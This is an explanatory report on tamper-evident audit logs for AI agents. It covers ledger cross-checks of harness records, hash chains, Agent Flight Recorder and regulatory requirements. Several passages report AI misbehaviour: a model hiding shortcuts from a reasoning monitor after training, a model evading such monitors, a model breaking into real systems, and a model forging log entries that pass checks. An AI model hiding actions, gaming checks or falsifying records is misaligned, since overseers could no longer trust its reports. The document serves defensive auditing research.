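| Policy decision | Added | Allowed under policy P-7, version 3 |
| Parent agent | Added | Planning agent, record 212 |

A log can easily omit an action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao points out that a draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) requires seven fields, including the requested action but not its recipient. In a log with only those fields, an email to a lawyer could look the same as an email to a newspaper.

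The source field would help the user who missed the meeting, because it would list the outsider's message among the agent's inputs. It can't prove that the message caused the mistake, since a model's output depends on all its inputs together.

The approval field needs stronger evidence than a click. In Zhao's example, another email goes to a press address. The firm's policy requires a grant from the authorization server, a separate program that issues permissions, but the server has no such grant. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, which shows only that the agent's software recorded a click under the user's account.

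Bindschaedler and colleagues also use separate fields to record what the model proposed, what the system ran and what changed as a result. In Watson's attack on Sudo, the first two fields would have differed.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that calls for systems to write each record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of the task. The safest way to log an email or a payment is to write one entry before the action and another after it. If the system crashes in between, the auditor can see from the unmatched entry which action to check.

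### Who should write the record

No single component can verify every field. In the example, the authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent's software logged the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with a hash it computed directly from the attachment. An auditor can rely on this email's record because three separate programs wrote matching entries.

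The harness is in the best position to record the inputs and the parent agent, but it is then reporting on its own work. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in the records kept by SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent refuses them all and asks for one, but saves neither the model's reply nor its own refusal. In tests with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. The harness had refused nearly all of the missing calls, so those calls changed no files. But an auditor looking for refused attempts wouldn't find them, and nothing in the record suggests that anything is missing.

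The record of an action's outcome should come from the component that carries out the action or receives it. Li and colleagues found that a tool can report that it has stopped a process that is still running. Whichever component signs the entries must keep its key where the agent can't read it, or the agent can sign false entries.

Few developers have set up their systems this way. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including Codex and Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

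### The 28 falsified records

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* in which a hash chain detected none of 28 false records. Dai and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. They ran aider, a coding harness, 28 times on 14 programming tasks, and kept a hash chain over the record it wrote.
2. In 14 runs, they made aider leave out the model's first reply.
3. In the other 14, they made it add a statement that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The model had never written this.
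4. They checked the hash chain, then compared each record with a ledger kept outside the harness.

The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it was bound to, because it covers whatever the harness writes, true or false. The ledger results are more informative. The ledger detected the falsehood in all 28 runs and flagged none of 28 unaltered aider records.

The ledger has two sources. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. The sandbox logs every file change and every process, including the process's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. Two checks compare the ledger with the harness's record, one for anything missing from the record and the other for anything missing from the ledger. Each record format needs a short rule for splitting records into comparable pieces, and some need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately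 adds.

Aider's records are simple, and the researchers knew what they had falsified. They also ran harder tests on altered copies of other records:

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with a DeepSeek model, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

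The single false alarm in the top row makes the check look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the check flagged 37 clean records. The other two rows don't have this problem.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a sentence the agent had written passed, because the check tested only whether the sentence was in the ledger. A stricter version, which lets each ledger entry match only once, caught all 50 attempts in the next round but flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

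A harness can also pass false results to the model. In 14 runs, the researchers tried to change failing test results to passing ones before the model received them, so the proxy's log recorded the false results too. In the 11 runs where a test actually failed, the test program's exit code in the sandbox log exposed the change.

All this assumes that the ledger's operator is honest. The model's provider has its own copy of the traffic, which the operator can't alter. For the 84 runs in the middle row of the table, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

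Reading a record on its own is a much less reliable way to detect alterations than comparing it with another record. In a separate test on 115 pairs of records, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49 percent of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. A Gemini model identified 85 percent of the altered copies but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the originals. People, judging by majority vote, identified 37 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent.

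### Why a signed log can't prove that it is complete

Zhao compares two possible histories of the same month to prove that a better signature wouldn't have helped. The firm claims that every external email its agent sent had a grant.

- In history w₁, the agent sends emails a and b, both with grants.
- In history w₂, it also sends email c, which has no grant, and its software leaves c out of the log.

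If R(w) is the log that history w leaves behind, then

R(w₁) = R(w₂) = (a, b),

with the same hashes and the same signatures. An auditor who has only this log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so the auditor can only answer "undecidable".

An auditor can't detect a forbidden action that leaves every record the auditor relies on unchanged. Giving an outsider regular copies of the log's latest hash doesn't help, because the action was never in the log.

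Zhao assumes that the firm may omit actions but never invents them, although Dai and colleagues showed that software can do both. Zhao's result still holds without this assumption, because dropping it only adds possible histories.

Disproving the claim is easier. One email in the gateway's log is enough, if the auditor can tell that the agent sent it and the authorization server's complete log has no grant for it. Supporting the claim requires a record that would have shown any violation. That record has to come from a point that every relevant action must pass, and the agent and its operators mustn't be able to change it. The following are plausible choices:

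| Action | Independent record |
|---|---|
| Sending email | The mail gateway's delivery log |
| Making a payment | The bank's statement |
| Running commands and changing files | A tracer outside the agent's sandbox |
| Changing cloud servers | The cloud provider's log |
| Calling the model | The provider's copy of the traffic |
| Approving an action | The authorization server's log |

The auditor then compares the logs in both directions. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log contains three emails and the gateway's contains four. The auditor can't tell whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the fourth. Giving each agent its own account would remove this doubt.

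If the agent can reach another mail server, though, the gateway's log has the same weakness as the agent's own.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder is designed for disputes between organizations that don't trust each other's logs. For example, one company's agent may hand a task to another company's agent, which then causes damage. The recorder handles each tool call in four steps:

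1. It intercepts the call and writes an event with eight parts: the proposed action, the policy decision, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources of the inputs, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task.
2. It stores the contents separately, encrypted if the operator wishes, and adds a short entry containing their hash to a hash chain.
3. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and combines this with the previous batch's result: Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁).
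4. It publishes Rₜ, which is 32 bytes long, on a blockchain, a public database that no single organization controls.

If someone later deletes a whole batch, the next published value won't match what remains.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing a batch. Publishing the results for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of events before the recorder published them. Batches of ten would shorten that period to ten seconds but raise the price on the low-cost network to about $23.

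The researchers altered a log of 10,000 made-up events at ten positions. By itself, the hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event because there was no later entry to reveal them, but the Merkle tree detected those changes. Only the published values revealed a second version of the log.

Separate fields also make the log easier to search. A text search for one policy decision returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned just that one.

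Like other tamper-evident logs, the recorder doesn't capture actions that bypass it or detect false events that an intruder writes. If the operator loses the stored contents, the published value proves only that they once existed. The operator can also delay publication, so someone has to watch for late batches. The researchers suggest using remote attestation to show that an unaltered program handles all tool calls, but they haven't built this.

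### Reasoning as testimony

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this text out of the log because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some providers' contracts forbid storing it. It is still worth keeping where the rules allow, because it may be the only clue to why an agent did something. But it is only the model's own account, so evidence of what the agent did has to come from elsewhere.

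A model's written reasoning can be a misleading record of what it did, as a mistake at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the developers meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

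Avoiding such penalties makes the reasoning more useful but doesn't make it reliable. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the finished model's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often evade a monitor that reads it, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. Reasoning can also be sincere and wrong, as when Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was breaking into real systems.

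An auditor should look for a record of each action the agent says it took. If the agent wrote that it had run the tests, the sandbox's log should contain a test process with a successful exit code.

Auditors who use language models to read records need to be especially careful, because the models can mislabel the source of their evidence. Dai and colleagues asked three models to quote their evidence and label its source. The models labeled 87, 96 and 94 percent of their quotations as supported by something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical check put the true figures at 69, 41 and 48 percent. If every entry were marked with the program that wrote it, the reader would not have to judge its source.

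### What to leave out

Entries about tool calls take up little space. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 of them need about 51 MB. The contents can be far larger, because many harnesses send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each of 200 steps adds 5 KB, a log of every request contains

5 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 100,500 KB,

or about 100 MB, although the conversation itself is only 1 MB long.

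Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash avoids most of this, but the log should still note each time the text was sent. Dai and colleagues' ledger had stored repeated tool results only once, and their stricter check wrongly flagged 21 of 28 clean records from one harness.

Privacy is a stronger reason to record less. Prompts can contain medical details, passwords and other people's emails, and a complete log collects them in one place. Replacing a sensitive value with its hash doesn't always hide it, because anyone who suspects that a field contains one of a thousand client names can hash all thousand and compare. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

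Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. The system derives the keys for each batch of events from a single batch key. If a court orders the operator to hand over the batch key, every event in the batch becomes readable. To erase an event permanently, the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key, because otherwise the system could derive the event's key again.

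Anything the designer leaves out makes some later question harder or impossible to answer:

| Left out | What the auditor may not be able to establish |
|---|---|
| Refused calls | Whether someone was testing the monitor's limits |
| Arguments | Who received the file |
| Sources of inputs | Whether the agent had read a hostile message before it acted |
| Successful reads | What an agent under an attacker's control could have leaked |
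| Changes to the agent's notes and settings | Why it behaved differently the next day |

The last row follows from Bishop's requirement that a log record every change to the state an auditor wants to reconstruct. Here, that state includes the agent's saved notes.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a short entry for every call, but encrypt the call's contents and delete them sooner than the entry. Zhao similarly suggests that an independent record should contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, and that there should be limits on who can read it and how long the operator keeps it. For example, a mail gateway can store the recipient and a hash of the attachment without storing the attachment.

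### What developers have to do now

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a research agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. Its companion report lists auditability among ten non-binding principles for managing AI agents. Under this principle, authorized people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a task and afterwards. Developers should record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and whoever deploys the agent should make any tampering with these records detectable.

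*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes that NIST's general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, includes protecting audit information from unauthorized changes and deletion. A site could provide this tamper resistance with access controls alone. Surapani and colleagues report that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has also called for logs that agents can't tamper with. A July 2026 NIST draft on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no set place to describe an approval step or a monitor.

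Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Whether the duty covers an agent depends on how the agent is used, so many agents won't be covered.

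| Source | Status | Requires tamper evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus companion report | Voluntary | Recommends it |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Catalog of security controls | Asks for protection against changes and deletion |
| IETF draft on agent identity | Unfinished standard | Yes, for anyone who follows the draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, with postponed dates | No |

Article 12 doesn't prescribe any cryptographic protection or specify which records would settle a particular claim. The companion report therefore overstates what European law requires when it describes regulators as converging on tamper-evident trails. Technical standards may fill some of the gaps in Article 12. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

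A signed log that omits an email would satisfy even the IETF draft's rule. Zhao therefore proposes that future guidance require each operator to name an independent writer for every kind of consequential action and regularly compare that writer's records with the agent's.
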